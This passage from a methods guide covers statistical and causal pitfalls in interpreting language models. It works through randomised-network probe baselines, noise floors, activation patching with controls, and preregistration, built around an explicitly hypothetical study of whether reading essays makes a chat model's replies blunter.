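| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or on uncorrected comparisons | The correlations in the random BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | One steering vector stands in for a change that differs between questions |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits each reproduce the behaviour |
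| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can read sentiment, so the researcher concludes that the model computes it |

A question is identifiable if the kind of evidence available allows only one answer. More data of the same kind can reduce estimation error but can't make an unidentifiable question identifiable.

The paper traces non-identifiability to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification mainly affects predictive methods such as probes, because many different predictors can fit the same data. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simple explanations. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods, because a network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Reducing it requires a wider range of interventions.

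In the paper's example of overdetermination, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two units $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off $B$ will find that $A$ alone reproduces every output, and may conclude that $A$ is the mechanism. Switching off $A$ instead could lead them to the same conclusion about $B$. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since both are equally simple.

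Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only $B$ matters. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters, so the one remaining explanation is that both units matter. But in a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

### Testing against randomised networks

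To find out whether a probe's success depends on training, a researcher can run the whole analysis again on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on copy $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the copies that do at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

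*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT with 100 randomised copies. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly beat probes on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers.

A third test used probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. The randomised copies kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference between the two was significant by the final layers. Most of the geographic information that the probes could read was therefore already in the token vectors.

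Failing this test means that the probe showed no clear improvement over what random processing of the same words preserves. The trained network may still contain the information.

### A hypothetical study of essays and bluntness

Suppose a user notices that a chat model gives harsher feedback after reading a long essay. The study described here would test whether reading the essay makes the model answer later, unrelated questions more bluntly. The study is hypothetical, and all its settings and results are invented.

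Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had six models read long political texts and compared their answers to survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. Answers generally moved towards the politics of the text, so length alone doesn't explain the shift. Yet in a smaller test with conservative texts, masking the 200 sentences most relevant to each question left Grok 4's rate of change at 90%. Geng and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

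*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. In the essay study, the estimand is the average difference in bluntness between replies after an essay and replies after a neutral text of the same length.

The researcher collects 20 opinion essays on different subjects, because a single essay could have an effect that others don't, and cuts each to 3,000 tokens. Each essay comes with ten questions that invite criticism but are unrelated to its subject, such as a short poem followed by "Is this any good?" The researcher uses eight essays and their 80 questions to develop the method, and sets aside the other 12 essays and their 120 questions until the final test.

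| Condition | What comparing it with the essay condition tests |
|---|---|
| No text | The total effect of adding the essay |
| Neutral text of 3,000 tokens | Whether the effect goes beyond length |
| Essay with its sentences shuffled | Whether the order of the argument matters |
| Essay marked as a quotation from someone else | Whether the effect depends on who appears to hold the views |

The text must reach the model in the same way in every condition. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) found that one condition produced varied answers when it came in a separate prompt before the task, but identical answers when it shared a prompt with the task or was in an uploaded file. In the essay study, the text always has its own user turn, followed by the same prewritten reply ("Thanks, I've read it") and then the question. Without the prewritten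 reply, the model's own comments on the essay would be another difference between conditions.

The neutral texts should have as many tokens as the essays, not just as many words. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text, matches length by counting words separated by spaces. The question can then still fall at different token positions in the two conditions, which affects the hidden states.

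*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) shows how much a length control can matter. It measures how far worked examples in a prompt move a model's hidden states, then subtracts the movement caused by random text of the same length. If the examples harmed performance by distorting the hidden states, larger remaining shifts should correlate with worse results. On the topic-classification task, they correlated with better results (rank correlation 0.65).

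*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text can change individual answers in ways that average accuracy doesn't show, and that longer texts generally change more answers. Each essay therefore has its own neutral text, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a single control text.

### Repeated samples and fixed replies

The model answers every question ten times in each condition, with random sampling. Another language model rates each reply's bluntness from 1 to 5 without being shown the condition, and people rate a subset of the replies to check these scores.

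*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. It recommends comparing conditions on the same questions, which can remove much of the data noise. With $Q$ questions and $K$ samples per condition, the standard error of the average difference is approximately

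$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2 + 2\sigma_s^2/K}{Q}},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is how much the effect varies between questions and $\sigma_s$ is how much repeated replies vary. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_s$ is 1, then 120 questions with ten samples each give a standard error of 0.061. Taking 100 samples per question lowers it to 0.047, but doubling the number of questions lowers it to 0.043 at a fifth of the cost.

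This formula treats the questions as independent, although questions that follow the same essay may shift together. The main test therefore uses one average difference for each of the 12 essays. If essays had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher can try all 4,096 combinations of signs and count how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

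For each question, the researcher also writes a blunt reply and a tactful reply with the same number of tokens, and scores both under every condition. Suppose the log-probabilities are as follows.

| Condition | Blunt reply | Tactful reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | −60 nats | −50 nats | −10 nats |
| Essay | −55 nats | −49 nats | −6 nats |

The blunt reply's surprisal falls by 5 nats and the tactful reply's by 1, so the relative shift towards bluntness is 4 nats. The two replies are the same length, so a difference in length cannot explain this shift, but the result applies only to these wordings.

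### How large a difference numerical noise can produce

Before interpreting a shift of 4 nats, the researcher needs to know how much the scores change when the text and weights stay the same. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times in batches with varying sets of other prompts. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. Larger batches increased the variation.

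The surprisal of unlikely replies can vary even when their probabilities barely change. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts at every probability. If one token's logit rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and the others stay the same, its probability $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)\varepsilon$ and its surprisal falls by about $(1-p)\varepsilon$.

| Token's probability | Change in probability | Change in surprisal |
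|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.25\,\varepsilon$ | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.001 | about $0.001\,\varepsilon$ | about $\varepsilon$ |

The rare token's surprisal is twice as noisy as the common token's, even though its probability looks far more stable. A study of unlikely replies should therefore measure the noise in surprisal directly.

Repeating a run on one setup may also make a result look more precise than it is. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) obtained identical outputs whenever they repeated a run in the same number format. But switching between two common 16-bit formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and test. For Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of answers to school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong. The changes mostly began where the two most likely tokens had almost equal logits.

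For the essay study, the researcher scores the neutral condition repeatedly while varying the batch size, graphics processor, inference software and number format. The differences between these runs set a noise floor, and a shift between conditions that is within this floor could have a numerical cause. A test from Chauvin and colleagues suits repeated measurements. It pools them, randomly divides them into two groups many times, and checks how often those groups differ as much as the two real ones.

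The main study uses one setup, with all conditions mixed in each batch. Otherwise, the short prompts without a text might run in larger batches than the long ones, so batch size would vary with the condition. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several random samples and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic if there is only one greedy run.

Changing the chat template gives the model different tokens, so it isn't numerical noise. Some templates add a default system message or the current date. The researcher should save the exact token IDs, keep the template fixed for the main test and repeat the study with another template as a separate check.

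### Reply length and the search through layers

Blunt replies are often short, so the rater may mistake brevity for bluntness. Comparing only replies of similar length would help, but if the essay shortens replies by removing polite qualifications, this correction would also remove part of the effect. The experiment in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) had this problem. Its training examples in a new style were much shorter than the originals, so the researchers added a version with the original answers cut to the same length. Cutting also removed hedges and clarifying questions, so the experiment could not separate the effects of length and style. The essay study should report results with and without a length correction, and measures of hidden-state paths should use the same number of tokens from every reply.

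The researcher can search freely for internal differences in the development set, then choose one layer and one measure to test on the unused essays. If the final test must cover all 32 layers, the sign-flipping procedure can correct for testing many layers at once. For each combination of signs, the researcher records the largest difference across the layers, measured in standard errors. A layer counts as significant only if its observed difference is larger than 95% of these maxima. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method takes into account that neighbouring layers often give similar results.

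A probe that predicts how blunt the reply will be from the hidden state at the end of the question is more useful than one that distinguishes essay runs from neutral runs. The latter would reveal little, since different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. The researcher compares the bluntness probe with probes on randomised copies of the model given the same prompts, and checks it separately in each condition because a direction's meaning can change with context.

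### Adding a patch and a control patch

The essay could influence the reply in two ways. The hidden states of the question, which the model computes after reading the essay, may already contain its influence. The reply's tokens may also attend to the essay directly. To separate these routes, the researcher scores the fixed replies after the essay, with some hidden states replaced at every layer by those from the matching neutral run:

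- **Question patch:** replace the states of everything after the essay, up to the start of the reply.
- **Text patch:** replace only the states of the essay itself, and keep the question's states as they were.
- **Both:** replace all of these. This must reproduce the neutral result, so it only checks that the code works.

If the question patch changes the difference between the blunt and tactful replies from −6 to −9 nats, it has removed three of the four nats the essay added, or 75% of the essay's effect.

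The control patch inserts states from the same question after a different essay of the same length. It also mixes two runs, but both come from the essay condition. If bluntness is a common effect of the essays, the control should preserve most of the bluntness.

Without a control, a patch that only disrupts the model can look like a successful one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), patching corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong yes-or-no answers, but inserting a random hidden state corrected 31.0%. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a patch made Gemma-3-27B produce the intended rhyme up to 96% of the time, while control patches almost never did. Disruption can easily flip a yes-or-no answer but is unlikely to produce one particular rhyme. The essay study compares only two replies, so it is closer to the yes-or-no case.

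*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) patches the five layers that a system prompt changed most and compares the effect with that of patching the five it changed least. The least-changed layers are a weak control, because replacing states that barely differ should have little effect in any layer.

The researcher also runs the patches in the other direction, from essay runs into neutral ones. If neither the question patch nor the text patch removes the bluntness alone, but the two together do, either route may be enough by itself to produce the bluntness, as with units $A$ and $B$.

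### Deciding in advance what would count against the hypothesis

Experiments on language models are easy to repeat, so researchers can try many versions and report only the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to influence a later estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, depending on the model, prompt and analysis.

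Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. For the essay study, the plan would include the exact model file, every prompt, the sampling settings, the rater's instructions and the rule for excluding unusable replies. It would also state how many versions the researcher tried during development. Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this makes it more necessary, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher can try.

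Suppose the researcher decides that an effect smaller than 0.2 points on the five-point scale would be too small to matter. The plan could then include these rules:

- If the 95% interval for essay minus neutral text lies entirely above 0.2, the result supports the hypothesis. If it lies entirely below 0.2, the result counts against it. Any other interval leaves the question open.
- If the ratings rise but the blunt fixed replies gain no more than the noise floor over the tactful ones, the result counts against a general shift towards bluntness.
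- If leaving out one essay brings the average below 0.2, the researcher makes no claim about essays in general.
- If the question patch removes less than 20 percentage points more of the effect than its control does, the result counts against the claim that the question's states are needed for the effect.

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) writes the claim for each possible outcome in advance and archives a digital fingerprint of the criteria before any measurements are taken. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists all its registered predictions, including those that failed. Its results met two of the seven applicable conditions it had set for rejecting a hypothesis.

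A final check is to repeat the study, unchanged, on a future model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this because results found by trying many analyses often fail to transfer to another model. The researcher must define in advance which release will qualify. Failing to reproduce the result would weaken the general claim, but wouldn't prove the first result false, since the two models may differ.

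### What each result would support

| Observation | Strongest claim it supports | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are blunter after the essays than after no text | Adding these essays makes replies to such questions blunter | Any long text would do the same |
| Replies are blunter after the essays than after neutral texts of equal length | Something about the essays besides length increases bluntness | The cause is their vocabulary or tone, not their arguments |
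| Shuffled essays have nearly the same effect | The order of the sentences contributes little | Single sentences still convey the arguments |
| The effect disappears when the essay is marked as a quotation | The way the essay is presented changes its effect | The model treats the label as an instruction to ignore the text |
| Blunt fixed replies become more likely relative to tactful ones | The essays shift predictions towards these blunt wordings | The wordings happen to resemble the essays |
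| Entropy at the start of the reply falls as bluntness rises | The essays change both | Lower entropy plays no part in the bluntness |
| The question's hidden states move further after the essays than after neutral texts | The essays change these states more | The extra movement reflects the essays' subjects |
| A probe predicts bluntness on new questions better than probes on randomised copies do | Training made information about the coming reply easier to read | The model doesn't use what the probe reads |
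| The question patch removes most of the effect and its control doesn't | The change in the question's states is needed for most of the effect on these replies | The patch works through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs |
| Neither patch alone removes the effect, but both together do | Neither route is needed while the other is intact | One route matters only when a patch disturbs the other |
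| The interval for essay minus neutral text lies entirely below 0.2 | Essays like these don't increase average bluntness by 0.2 points or more | Larger effects on different questions cancel out |
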